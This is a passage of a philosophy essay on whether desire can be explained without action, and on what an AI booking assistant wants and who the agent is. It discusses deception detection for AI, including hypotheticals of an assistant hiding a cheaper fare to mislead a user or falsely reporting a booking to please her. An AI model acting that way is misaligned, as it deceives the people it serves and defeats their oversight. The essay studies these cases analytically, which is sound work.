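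The concept thesis could survive even if Strawson is right about the Weather Watchers. Döring and Eker mention acts throughout their conditions and don't claim to explain desire in other terms. Alvarez holds that having a desire is partly a matter of all the ways it could show itself, including action. So on her account we need the concept of acting to explain what desires are, even though a particular creature could have desires and never act. To refute the concept thesis, Strawson would have to explain Wendy's longing without mentioning action, and he proposes to do this by appealing to what would please her.

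## Accounts of desire that begin with pleasure, value or learning

Like Strawson, other philosophers start from something other than action. They explain desire by how good things seem, by what a creature learns from, or by what its states of mind evolved to do. If any of these explanations works without the idea of acting, the concept thesis is false.

The hard part is explaining what makes a desire a desire for one thing rather than another. Any explanation of a desire has to mention what the person wants, so an explanation of wanting to buy bread can mention buying. A fairer test is a desire for something that isn't an action, such as Wendy the Weather Watcher's desire for snow rather than rain. An account passes if it can explain what makes this a desire for snow without mentioning anything Wendy does or would do.

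### Pleasure

On Strawson's theory, "Wendy wants snow" means that she would be pleased if it seemed to be snowing and displeased if it seemed not to be. If somebody in a tree above her drops scraps of white paper and she takes them for snow, she will be delighted, but she wants snow and not paper. The theory gets this right because it identifies the object of her desire with what seems to her to be happening, not with whatever causes her pleasure. It also avoids Wittgenstein's objection that if a punch in the stomach took away someone's appetite for an apple, the punch would count as what they had wanted. On Strawson's theory it wouldn't count, because people don't enjoy being punched.

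If wanting something is being disposed to enjoy it, then someone who looks for an apple but would also be delighted with a pear wants a pear too. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers defends a version of this theory that avoids the problem. He thinks that a desire is a representation of an action or outcome "with pleasure built into it". When a woman considers going to the bakery, she pictures the bread, her brain responds with some degree of pleasure, and the pleasure becomes part of the picture. Similarly, someone looking for an apple takes pleasure in the thought of an apple, even if a pear would please her just as much. This also explains how a woman can want her grandchildren to prosper after her death, since the thought pleases her now.

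Carruthers adds that a desire includes an automatic urge to move, which leads to action unless the person suppresses it. But he thinks the pleasure, not the urge, enters directly into decisions, so a pleasure theorist could leave the urge out.

Explaining pleasure itself without reference to action is harder. Many philosophers define a pleasure as an experience that one wants to have or to continue, which would make it circular to explain desire by pleasure. Carruthers rejects this definition because people enjoy finishing an onerous task without wanting it to go on. He thinks that pleasure represents how useful things are to an organism, and that it has a particular role in learning and decisions. But most decisions are decisions to do something, so if we need this role to say what pleasure is, we need the idea of action too.

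Strawson's best reply is that pleasure needs no definition, because we know from experience what it is, and a creature that had never acted could know it equally well. If so, his theory passes the test, though it could still be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the view that pleasure is normally an effect of getting what one desires, so desire must be something else. On this view, snow pleases Wendy *because* she wants it.

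Addiction is another difficulty. According to a review of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, much research indicates that people can badly want a drug even when it gives them no pleasure and they expect none.

Carolyn Morillo reached a pleasure theory by a different route. She argued that desires must be independent of action because they explain it nontrivially. She then identified desires with episodes of pleasure, and episodes of pleasure with releases of dopamine by the brain's reward system. Her first step shows at most that a desire is not itself an action or a tendency to act, so we might still need the idea of action to explain what a desire is. Her second step is doubtful because there is evidence, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that rats without a reward system still enjoy tastes.

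### Appearing good

In his chapter of Lauria and Deonna's collection, Graham Oddie argues that desiring something is having it appear good to you. Something can appear good to a person who judges that it isn't, just as a stick in water looks bent to people who know it is straight. For example, another drink may look good to a man who judges that it would be bad for him. On this view, Wendy wants snow and not rain because only snow appears good to her.

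Part of Oddie's argument is that desires give people reasons. He contrasts Quinn's radio man with a woman who turns on radios because having them on seems good to her. She has some reason to do it. The man has only a disposition he can't stop, like someone who can't help blushing, and Oddie thinks it gives him no reason to turn radios on.

Oddie's definition does not mention action, but an explanation of "good" might. If good things are those we have reason to bring about, then snow appears good to Wendy only if it appears to be something she has reason to bring about, and bringing something about is acting. Many philosophers instead say that good things are those it is fitting to desire. This explanation does not mention action, but it makes the definition circular, because desiring snow would then be explained as snow seeming fitting to desire.

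Oddie can reply that a rose looks red to people who have no theory of colour, and that snow can look good to Wendy even if nobody can define goodness. This is reasonable, but we learn less about desire if we take the appearance of goodness as basic. We can test people's colour vision without asking what colours they like, but it is much less clear how we could find out that snow looks good to Wendy without finding out that she wants it.

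Gregory (2017), in *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, objects that desires often follow our beliefs rather than how things appear. The trailer for *The King's Speech* made the film look dull, but critics and friends had praised it, so he wanted to see it and went. *Conan the Barbarian* looked thrilling, but he had heard it was terrible and did not much want to see it. Oddie might say that the praise made the first film seem good after all. Gregory answers that testimony doesn't change appearances in this way, and a stick in water does still look bent whatever anyone tells us.

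Oddie gives an opposing example. According to a review of *Value, Reality and Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks someone who believes a thing is good only because other people say so may well have no desire for it. Both descriptions sound right, perhaps because "want" has a strong sense and a weak one. Gregory wanted to see *The King's Speech* in the weak sense, in which people want to go to the dentist, even if the trailer didn't make him want to see it in the strong sense.

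### Believing that one has a reason

Gregory's own view is that desires are beliefs:

To desire to φ is to believe that one has a normative reason to φ.

Here φ stands for an action, and a normative reason is something that counts in favour of doing it. The definition explicitly mentions action. Gregory offers it only for desires to do things, which he takes to be the standard case, and he suggests treating other desires as desires to act to bring something about. But the football supporter wants his team to win without his help, so he does not want to act to bring about the victory. Wendy knows she can't affect the weather, so she presumably doesn't believe she has a reason to do anything about it. Gregory would have to say that she only wishes for snow.

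Gregory distinguishes desiring to do something from being motivated to do it. Sally, for example, knows she has very good reasons to stop smoking, but she goes on smoking. Gregory thinks she wants to stop but lacks the motivation. He compares desire to beer, which has the power to make people drunk but doesn't always do so. On his account, a desire to stop smoking is a belief about an action, whether or not it leads to one. If he is right, we need the concept of acting to explain the desire to do something, but not for Anscombe's reason, which is that trying to get something is the primitive sign of wanting it.

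Gregory's account has trouble with animals. A cat wants milk, but it seems unlikely to have beliefs about what counts in favour of drinking it. Gregory replies that cats may have a minimal grasp of reasons, just as they have a minimal grasp of what milk is, or that they have only drives and no desires. On the second reply, a cat stalking a bird would want it only in a loose sense, although for Anscombe this is one of the clearest cases of wanting.

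### Learning from rewards

Fred Dretske proposed that a creature's desires determine which outcomes it learns from. Timothy Schroeder turned this into a definition of desire in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), and Arpaly and Schroeder developed it further in *In Praise of Desire*. On their view, to desire something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward. Pober (2024) explains in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* that "reward" is a technical term for whatever triggers a certain kind of learning. In this sense, a creature can receive a reward without having worked for it or deserved it.

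Pober describes an experiment in which Wolfram Schultz and colleagues gave monkeys apple juice if they pressed the left of two levers when a light blinked. At first the monkeys pressed both levers erratically, and dopamine cells in the midbrain became more active when the juice arrived. Later the monkeys pressed only the left lever, and the cells responded to the light instead of the juice.

A common explanation is that these cells signal a *prediction error*, the difference between how well things are going and how well the animal's brain had predicted they would go. We can calculate it as follows:

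prediction error = reward received + (discount × value now expected) − value previously expected

In symbols, this is δ = *r* + γ*V*′ − *V*. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the juice is worth 10, the discount is 0.9, and the monkey can't predict when the light will come on. We can ignore the lever and treat the light and the juice as two successive steps:

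- On the first trial, the light means nothing to the monkey. When the juice arrives, the error is 10 + (0.9 × 0) − 0 = 10.
- Positive errors raise the value expected after the light, until it reaches 10. The juice then produces no error, because 10 + (0.9 × 0) − 10 = 0.
- The light now does produce one, because it is unexpected good news: 0 + (0.9 × 10) − 0 = 9.
- If the light comes on and no juice follows, the error is 0 + (0.9 × 0) − 10 = −10, and the expected value falls again.

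The juice's value of 10 is an input to the equation. On Schroeder's theory, that value comes from the monkey's desire. The monkey wants juice because its brain is organised so that representing juice contributes to a positive learning signal. If representing snow has the same effect in Wendy's brain, and representing rain does not, she wants snow.

We have not mentioned action so far, but Pober says the signal changes *behaviour*, making whatever the animal did to get the reward more likely in future. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, similarly introduces this kind of learning as a way for an agent to optimise its behaviour. If a reward is by definition something that strengthens behaviour, then we have explained wanting partly by what creatures do, and Wendy can't want anything.

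Schroeder can answer that creatures learn thoughts and associations as well as movements. The signal strengthens recently active connections between mental states, and one thought can lead to another as well as to a movement. Suppose that grey clouds make Wendy think of snow, and then it snows. If the signal makes grey clouds more likely to remind her of snow next time, a reward has changed how she thinks without her having done anything. On his theory, a creature that can neither move nor feel can therefore still have desires.

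Learning from rewards is different from merely noticing which things occur together. Wendy could do the latter with clouds and snow even if she didn't care about snow. Reward learning depends on a signal that would be positive for snow and not for rain, even if clouds predicted both equally well. We can describe that difference without mentioning action, so the learning theory can explain wanting without reference to acting.

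### What the reward is

The theory has more difficulty identifying the right object. Pober imagines Marge, who expects to hate frog legs, tries them to please her host, and loves them. He also imagines Homer, who loved Milky Way bars as a child. Homer buys one and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. Schroeder's theory seems to imply that Marge wanted frog legs all along and that Homer did not want the Milky Way. This is the same problem as with the pear, because Russell identified what someone wanted by what brought quiet, and Schroeder identifies it by what proves rewarding. On either theory, people can be surprised by what they wanted.

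Pober suggests on Schroeder's behalf that Marge wanted something more general, such as food that tastes like chicken, and didn't know that frog legs do. But he prefers a different theory, that desiring something consists in one's reward system *predicting* that it will be rewarding. Homer wanted the bar because his reward system predicted a reward, as his watering mouth showed. Marge didn't want frog legs until she had tried them because, before then, her reward system didn't predict one.

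Hunger raises a related problem. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Three Faces of Desire* reports that, for Schroeder, people want food only as a means to keeping their blood sugar and other bodily conditions at certain levels, which they want for its own sake. The reviewer objects that a hungry child reaching for a roll surely wants more than this for its own sake. Pober's revision doesn't clearly help, because we still need to know whether the child's brain predicts the roll, its taste or the change in her blood, and the reward system may well respond to all three. The child's reaching suggests that she wants the roll, but a theory that has to appeal to her reaching explains her wanting by reference to action.

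Pober also relies on action to choose between the two theories. He argues that desires move people to get things, so a desire must be active before the person gets what they want, and a response to a reward that has already arrived comes too late to move anyone to get it. Arpaly and Schroeder rely on action earlier in their argument. They take desires to be whatever states cause the actions, feelings and thoughts that we associate with desire, and then use neuroscience to find out what those states are.

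This doesn't make their definition circular. People first picked out water as the liquid in rivers and lakes, but a chemist can say what water is without mentioning rivers. Similarly, Arpaly and Schroeder could say what desire is without mentioning action. If that is enough to explain desire, a successful learning theory would refute the concept thesis. But if someone asks why this kind of learning should count as *wanting*, Arpaly and Schroeder have to cite what it leads people to do, feel and think. They might be able to cite only feelings and thoughts, though their evidence about monkeys depends heavily on what the monkeys do.

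It is also uncertain whether the theory is true. People with Parkinson's disease, whose dopamine systems are damaged, lose motivation, and rats bred without a working dopamine system starve unless someone feeds them or stimulates them with caffeine. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that these findings may show only that desires need the dopamine system to lead to action, not that all desires are located there.

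### What desires are for

Ruth Millikan identifies desires by their biological function. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals with hearts survived and had offspring with hearts. Millikan (2014), in *Naturalizing Intentionality*, calls pumping the heart's *proper function*. Roughly, a thing's proper functions are the past effects that explain why things of its kind, or the mechanisms that produce them, were selected. A desire's proper function is to help bring about its own fulfilment. The fox's desire is for food, rather than for rest or a blow on the head, because states like it got earlier foxes fed.

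This improves on Russell's account. Millikan emphasises in *Proper functions* that a thing's function depends on its history and not merely on what it is now disposed to do. A thing can therefore have a function it never performs, as most dandelion seeds never grow into dandelions. In *Pushme pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) uses the same idea to explain how a representation can be mistaken. The idea also explains how people can want to build perpetual motion machines even though they always fail.

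But "bring about" might refer to action or just to causation. If it refers to causation, the account attributes desires to too many things. When a person shivers, a state of her nervous system has the function of warming her up, but that state is not a desire for warmth. The hormone that bends a plant's stem has the function of bringing the leaves into the light, but the plant doesn't want anything. If "bring about" means getting the creature to act, the account excludes these cases, but then it uses the concept of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly classes it as a variant of the action-based theory.

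Millikan's best reply is that behaviour can have a function without being an action. We can say that a fox's pounce has the proper function of catching prey without deciding whether the fox is acting. A desire could then be a state that brings about its own fulfilment by producing such behaviour, guided by what the creature perceives and believes. This excludes the hormone, and it gives a functionalist a better way to describe behaviour than by joint angles. But someone who blinks when a ball flies at her face has perceived the ball, and the blink has the function of protecting her eye, though she may not have wanted to do anything. We could require the behaviour to be more flexible, or more responsive to her beliefs, but each added requirement brings us closer to describing an action.

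New desires seem to be a problem for Millikan's account, since none of the woman's ancestors wanted bread from this bakery. Millikan can answer that a mechanism may have the function of producing different things in different circumstances. A photocopier, for example, has the function of copying whatever is on the glass, including pages nobody has copied before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* adds that functions can come from processes similar to natural selection, so some might come from the woman's own learning.

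A want for tomorrow to be sunny is harder to explain, because no such want has ever helped to bring about sunshine. Millikan could say that this want gets its function from the mechanism that also produces our useful desires, even though it can't perform that function. But this reply won't work for Wendy if no Weather Watcher has ever been able to act, because the mechanism that produces her longing for snow would never have brought about anything that anyone longed for. On Millikan's account, a creature that can't act can want things only if its ancestors, or perhaps its younger self, could act.

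| Account | What fixes the object | Does action enter? | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | What would please her if it seemed so, or what she enjoys thinking of | No, if experience alone tells us what pleasure is | An addict who craves a drug without enjoying it |
| Appearing good | What appears good to her | No, unless goodness involves reasons to act | A film that looks dull but that she wants to see |
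| Belief about reasons | What she believes she has reason to do | Yes, openly | A supporter who wants his team to win without his help |
| Learning | What her reward system treats, or predicts, as a reward | Not in the definition, but in deciding which state counts as desire | A hungry child reaching for a roll |
| Biological function | What the state has the function of bringing about | Yes, unless behaviour with a function is enough | Wendy's longing for snow |

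## What an AI system does, and who does it

When the woman crosses the road to buy bread, nobody doubts that she is doing something, or that she is the one doing it, so we can say what she wants by describing what she does. With a chatbot, people disagree on both points. If the identification thesis is true, they can't settle what the chatbot wants until they agree on what it does and which thing does it.

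Suppose Maria types "Book me the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday" into an AI assistant. A few minutes later, she has a seat and her bank balance is €90 lower. The assistant is built around a *language model*, a neural network trained on a vast amount of text. Given some text, the network computes how likely each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) is. Another program picks a likely token and adds it to the text, and the network starts again with the longer text. Some of the resulting text appears on Maria's screen as messages, and some is in a format that the surrounding software treats as a command, such as to search an airline's website or make a payment. Engineers refer to this as *calling a tool*.

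### One booking, four acts

We could describe what the assistant does in at least four ways, and each suggests a different want:

- It emits tokens. Then it wants to continue the text in a likely way.
- It sends Maria a message. Then it wants her to know that she has a seat.
- It calls a tool. Then it wants a payment to reach the airline.
- It carries out the whole task. Then it wants Maria to have the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday.

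The woman's trip to the bakery also has several descriptions, so having several is not a problem in itself. She buys bread, which she wants to do, and wears down her heels, which she doesn't want to do. To find out what the assistant wants, we need to know which descriptions of what it does are like "buys bread" and which are like "wears down her heels". We can ask the woman what she wants, and Maria can ask the assistant. The assistant will answer, but its answer is another message, and people disagree about whether its messages express wants at all.

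The task that shaped a system is not a complete description of what the system does. Developers trained the assistant's network to predict the next token, and some people conclude that the assistant only emits tokens. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this inference the "redescription fallacy". Developers also give a chatbot's network further training, for instance to produce answers that people rate highly. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, make a similar point about goals. One could say that every animal's goal is to pass on its genes, but animals don't think about that in particular, and a hungry fox, for example, wants the rabbit.

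### Who books the flight

The trained network consists of billions of numbers, which stay the same while people use it. The same network that is helping to book Maria's flight may also be helping somebody in Oslo write a speech against air travel. If the network is the agent, wanting Maria to fly to Lisbon seems too specific a want for it. A better candidate is something it might want in every conversation, such as to please the user.

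The agent could instead be the running copy of the network that handles Maria's conversation. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, assumes that the agent is a physical copy, because an abstract model has no causal power of its own. He adds that there may be a case for treating each chat session as a separate agent. Such an agent may well want Maria to have her flight, but it stops existing soon after she gets it.

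Or perhaps the agent is the character the assistant presents. By default, that character is a helpful and honest assistant, but Maria can ask for a grumpy travel agent who hates Lisbon. The grumpy character wants her to go somewhere else, but her payment still goes through. An actor who plays Iago doesn't want to ruin Othello. Similarly, Smith and colleagues find it unclear whether a model that plays a deceptive character intends to deceive anyone.

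We could also count the network and its software together as the agent. The software stores Maria's request and passes it to the network at each step. If an engineer switched to another company's network halfway through, the assistant would probably still book the flight. In that case, the assistant would still want to book it after its original network had been replaced.

Maria could also be the one who booked the flight. We say that she books it when she uses an ordinary website, but an ordinary website, unlike the AI system, doesn't search for another flight when the cheapest one sells out.

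### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett proposed a way to ascribe wants that seems to avoid these questions. As Frankish explains, Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, we apply the laws of physics to it. From the *design stance*, we assume it will do what it is designed to do. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as rational. We work out what it ought to believe, given what it can perceive, and what it ought to desire, given its needs. Then we predict it will do whatever is rational in light of those beliefs and desires. If this gives us many reliable predictions that we could not feasibly get another way, Dennett holds that the thing is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" and that it really has the desires too.

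Nobody could predict the assistant's choice of flight by tracing the physical effects of Maria's request through billions of parameters. From the design stance, we can predict that the assistant will do something helpful, but not which flight it will choose. But if we suppose that it wants the cheapest flight, and believes that one flight costs €90 and the others cost more, we can predict that it will book the €90 flight.

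Dennett also tells us to ascribe no more than we need for our predictions. He allows that a thermostat has a simple desire, but not a desire about rooms or temperatures, because it can't distinguish these from other things.

The intentional stance doesn't require us to know how the assistant works inside, but we still have to describe what it does. We predict that it will *pay for the €90 flight*, and we couldn't predict the exact tokens. Frankish accepts that we can generally predict the drift of a chatbot's answers but not its words. Similarly, we can predict that a thirsty animal will go to the water but not which route it will take. Someone who recorded only tokens would hardly know whether our prediction had come true. So the stance doesn't let us identify wants without describing actions, and people who accept the identification thesis would say that nothing could.

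Dennett's method helps more with the question of who acts, because we can compare how well we predict behavior when we treat different things as rational. We can predict much more about Maria's flight from "this assistant wants to find her the cheapest flight" than from "the network wants to please people." However, two descriptions may both be useful, and then the method doesn't require us to choose between them.

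Dennett's critics object that his account makes wanting depend on who is watching. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) says many people will think Dennett makes agency depend too much on the observer. List would instead ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an agent. He points out that humans are also made of mindless parts, so an AI system isn't disqualified from being an agent just because it is at bottom a digital computer. Dennett could reply that the observer may be picking out a real pattern in what the system does. This answers the charge that the observer invents the want, but it leaves open whether every such pattern is a pattern of wanting.

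### Frankish's chat game

Frankish applied Dennett's method to a chatbot. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac was married, and it answered "Berdychiv, Ukraine". He then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride was, and where somebody called Sally should go to see the town where her favourite author, Balzac, was married. The answers fitted together, and Frankish thinks he could have predicted them only by attributing to the model the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. (In another trial it replied that he was married in Paris.)

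Desires are harder to ascribe to a language model. People usually tell others things because they want to inform, warn or persuade them. Frankish sees no reason to think that a model has such wants, because informing people satisfies no need that it has. Yet if it wants nothing, it has no reason to say anything. He therefore proposes that it wants to play what he calls the *chat game*, in which a single player receives text and must produce replies that would be cooperative by the standards of human conversation. Frankish thinks that this one desire explains everything a chatbot says. On his account, a chatbot believes a great deal but wants only to play, which makes it "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt". On this view, the assistant writes "You have a seat" to make a move in the game, not to inform Maria.

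Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in the opposite direction, as Millière and Buckner report. In their view, when we ordinarily say that chatbots answer questions, we mean it literally, and we have as much reason to say it of chatbots as of people. Since only something with beliefs and intentions can answer a question, they conclude that we are justified in ascribing those to chatbots too. They infer the want from the act, whereas Frankish denies that there is such an act because he thinks the want is missing. If we can't explain answering without wanting, or wanting without acting, neither side has a neutral starting point.

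Frankish's argument from needs is doubtful, because he says a chess computer wants to play chess, which it doesn't need to do. If a machine can want something it doesn't need, then the assistant might want to inform Maria without needing to. His appeal to parsimony is stronger. If a desire to play the chat game already explains the assistant's messages, then ascribing a desire to inform her adds nothing to our predictions.

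But this holds only if the assistant does nothing except chat. Frankish explains that we ascribe richer desires to people because their talk is part of a much larger pattern that includes nonverbal actions. Maria's assistant spends her money and gets her a seat, so by the same reasoning it may want more than to chat. Even if the payments count as further moves in the game, that game is hard to distinguish from booking flights, because the player must find real flights, pay real money and start again when a purchase fails.

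### Assistants with goals on file

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) argues that some existing AI systems have desires. It discusses *language agents*, which combine a language model with software for storing observations, goals and plans. In one experiment, researchers put language agents in a simulated town called Smallville and gave one of them the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met and invited every resident, asked what they would like to do at the party, and used their suggestions in its planning. It would be hard to explain what these conversations had in common without mentioning the party.

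Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the agent wanted to hold a party, at least on the dispositional theory and on views like Dennett's. They identify its desire with a sentence in its memory that states the goal. The sentence counts as a desire because the software makes the model use it in forming plans, and the agent then acts on those plans. A sentence alone isn't enough, and they don't claim that it is. Writing "You want bread" in a woman's diary, for example, doesn't make her want any.

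This argument relies on a broad notion of acting that includes verbal behaviour. The residents of Smallville act by describing what they choose to do, and the simulation makes those descriptions true. Someone who doubts that a chatbot acts may also doubt that these agents do. That doubt is harder to maintain about Maria's assistant, which pays a real airline.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more cautious. They conclude that language models have internal states that represent the world, but leave open whether the models have stable dispositions to act. They don't think it matters much that a model only produces text, since a person who could do nothing but write could still want things.

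Goldstein and Levinstein are more worried about instability. A small change in the wording of a request can make a model behave very differently, so it is hard to see its behaviour as different means to one end. They suggest two possible replies. Perhaps each session produces a different agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or perhaps the model has a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and misleads people when that serves the goal. These replies disagree about who the agent is, and so about what it wants. The session would want to book Maria's flight, while the model would want to please her and would book the flight as a means to that.

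Goldstein and Levinstein also mention that users set an agent's goals, and that many agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones, but neither fact seems to rule out wanting. A human travel agent who books a flight because a client asked her to still wants to book it, and a man who forgets everything overnight can want his breakfast. Their more serious worry is that a model's behaviour may come from its training, its developers' instructions, the user's request and other influences, with no clear order among them. People have conflicting wants too, but someone's behaviour could be so disorganised that we would stop explaining it by wants.

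### Learning, and having something at stake

According to Millière and Buckner, the philosopher Patrick Butlin connects agency with the ability to learn to choose outputs because they help to achieve a goal over several steps. Many systems built on language models arguably have this ability. To have desires, a system must also use its goals in practical reasoning and must have acquired a coherent set of them by learning. Most language agents do not meet the second requirement, because their designers specify their goals.

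If learning matters, it also matters which thing we count as the agent. The network learned from people's ratings during training, but its numbers don't change while it helps to book Maria's flight. The running copy can adapt within the conversation, for instance by avoiding an airline whose website has just rejected her card, but it loses this information afterwards unless the software keeps a note. Theories that explain desire by reward learning have the same difficulty, because the network has the history of rewards, but it is the running copy, or the network and software together, that has a use for a flight to Lisbon.

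Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, deny that language models are autonomous agents at all. They concede that on a computational view of the mind, language models easily count as agents. But they favour theories that start from living bodies, and derive three conditions from them:

- An agent produces and maintains itself by its own activity. A fox that never catches anything dies, but nothing happens to a language model if it books the wrong flight.
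- An agent generates its own norms or goals. Maria and the developers supply the assistant's.
- An agent is the origin and continuing source of its dealings with its surroundings. The assistant waits for Maria to write, so Barandiaran and Almendros think it meets this condition only in part.

"Transforming Agency" calls ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton", which can take part in purposeful activities without having purposes. The paper is right that a fox has something at stake in a hunt and a language model has nothing comparable at stake in making a booking. It is less clear that wanting requires having something at stake, since we understand stories in which gods who can't die and need nothing still want things.

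Even if language models are not agents, we need the capacity thesis to infer from this that they want nothing. Strawson's example of the Weather Watchers casts doubt on that thesis, but it is little help to someone who thinks that chatbots have wants, because the Weather Watchers at least have feelings about the weather. If a language model neither acts nor feels anything, we seem to have no reason left to say that it wants something.

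### Saying one thing and doing another

The dispute affects efforts to detect deception by AI systems. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Researchers need clear examples of deception and honesty to test a detector, and they can't label those examples without knowing what the model believes and is trying to achieve.

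If we know two of a person's or animal's beliefs, desires and actions, we can usually make a good guess about the third. An animal probably wants to eat, escape, fight or mate, so we can infer something about its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, researchers are often unsure of both its beliefs and its goals.

It is also unclear what an AI system does. Smith and colleagues point out that there is no strong distinction between action and utterance in purely conversational settings. The best evidence of a lie is an action that contradicts the liar's words. If a man says a bridge is safe and then wades across the river, we treat his wading as better evidence of what he believes than his words. But suppose Maria's assistant could only talk, and told her first that the €90 flight was the cheapest and later that there was one for €70. We would have no action to show which statement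 it believed.

This problem arises in conversation, but not with all text. Signing a contract and transferring money also produce text, but a payment goes through whether or not Maria believes anything, while a message has its effect through somebody who reads and believes it. If the assistant tells her that there is nothing cheaper than €90 while its records show that it found a seat for €70, we can check its words against those records.

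Smith and colleagues agree that models which use tools may provide better evidence, but warn that the models' behaviour is often difficult to interpret. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets it into the garden. We could test this by watching what it does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it whines as before, it probably isn't thinking about what its owner believes. Similarly, an assistant may have hidden the €70 flight to mislead Maria, or it may have picked up a habit in training of not mentioning airlines with bad reviews. Because the action is the same either way, we have to find out what the assistant would do in other situations.

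### Looking inside the network

We can inspect a network in far more detail than a brain, so it might seem better to look for its wants directly. Researchers have had some success in finding representations of other things. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A simpler program, called a *probe*, used the activity inside the model to identify whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Millière and Buckner report that researchers could also change this activity so that the model chose its next move as if a square had a different colour. Goldstein and Levinstein think that such access will make it easier to find out whether models have beliefs and desires, if these are internal representations with the right role.

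Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply that we can't tell what role an internal state has without observing behaviour in many different circumstances. In an example they borrow from neuroscience, nobody who studied only an ostrich feather would discover that flight exists. We have to see that birds fly by flapping their wings before we can ask what feathers contribute.

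One example comes from research on how a model writes rhyming couplets. The model settles on "hat" as the final word, but "cat" continues to influence what it writes. Williams takes this as evidence that the model hasn't committed to "hat" in the way a person commits to an intention. Friedman and Duede point out that people who have made up their minds often keep a Plan B, and that this affects how they carry out Plan A. The finding is therefore consistent with both a committed planner and an uncommitted one, and looking more closely at this couplet alone might not tell us which the model is.

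The same could happen with wants. Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity in the network whenever Maria's assistant chooses a cheap flight. The pattern could be a desire for her to save money, or a belief that *she* wants to save money. To find out, they could have her say that her employer is paying and that she cares only about arriving early. If the pattern persists and the assistant still books the cheapest flight, it looks more like the assistant's own desire. If the pattern disappears and the assistant books the earliest flight, it looks more like a belief about Maria.

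This supports the evidence thesis for AI systems, because we need to observe their behaviour to interpret what we find inside them. It doesn't establish the identification thesis, because once researchers have learned from behaviour what a pattern of activity does, they might be able to recognise it in a model that isn't acting. Friedman and Duede say only that current techniques fall short and leave open whether better ones could succeed.

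Their own proposal doesn't avoid the dispute about action either. They want researchers to study what models do while varying their training, instructions, available tools and earlier conversation. They treat a model as taking part in a conversation, and suggest classifying its outputs as questions, challenges, assertions or uses of tools. But Frankish denies that chatbots assert anything. Researchers therefore have to decide what a model is doing before they can use its behaviour to interpret its internal states.

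### What tools change

Tool-using agents make this decision much easier. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that divide a large task into smaller ones, edit several files, run tests, and try something else when the tests fail. The agents often write a plan and then follow it. The tokens differ from one attempt to the next, but all the attempts are directed at producing a working program. We can explain why an agent runs the tests again after a failure by saying that it is repairing the program, but not by saying only that it is emitting likely tokens, which would be equally true if it were writing a poem.

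Maria's assistant passes the same test if it tries another airline when a flight sells out, rejects a €70 fare because the baggage fee makes it more expensive overall, and stops searching once she has a seat. Its responses are then closer in variety to those of the cat stalking a bird than to those of a thermostat. This doesn't prove that it wants anything, since even shivering has a goal, and Barandiaran and Almendros could accept this description. But they would have to base their denial that the assistant wants to book the flight on what the assistant is, and could no longer say that it isn't doing anything.

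It is harder to say who acts. We could change one part of the assistant at a time and see what else changes. If Maria asks for Porto instead, the destination changes, so the want to get her to Lisbon depends on her request and lasts only for this session. If engineers replace the network and the assistant starts to favour direct flights that nobody asked for, that preference depends on the network. If she asks for a grumpy travel agent, perhaps only the wording of the messages changes. But these tests show what a want depends on, which may not be what has the want. The woman's want for bread depends on her empty stomach, but we know that the want belongs to the whole person. The best candidate for what wants to book this flight is the running network together with its software, because these carry out the booking, but we needn't ascribe every want to the same thing.

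It is also unclear what the assistant wants. It may want Maria to have a flight, to be pleased, or to give the conversation a high rating. A successful booking fits all three. These wants could lead to different actions if the payment fails, because the assistant could then please her just as well, for the moment, by telling her that she has a seat.

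## Inferring an AI system's goals from its behaviour

Maria's assistant booked her a €90 flight when it could have booked one for €120. The natural explanation is that it wants to save her money. Computer scientists call inferring goals from choices *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a *reward function*, which gives each outcome a number, and the system learns a *policy* (a rule for what to do in each situation) that earns a high total reward. In the inverse problem, we know the policy and look for a reward function that explains it.

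### Why one policy fits many goals

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that this problem always has a useless solution. If every outcome has the same reward, no policy earns more than any other, so every policy is optimal. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues note that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any system whose outputs we treat as decisions. The assistant could therefore have made the same bookings without caring which flight Maria gets.

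We can exclude that solution by asking for a goal that explains why the assistant booked this flight and not the other. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a problem that remains. Behaviour comes from both a goal and a way of pursuing it, which the paper calls a *planner* and which may be competent, biased or hopeless. If *R* is the reward function and *p* is the planner, the policy is *p*(*R*). We observe only the policy and have to infer both *p* and *R* from it.

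At least three pairs fit the assistant's booking:

| How it chooses | Reward for the cheaper flight | Reward for the dearer flight | What it books |
|---|---|---|---|
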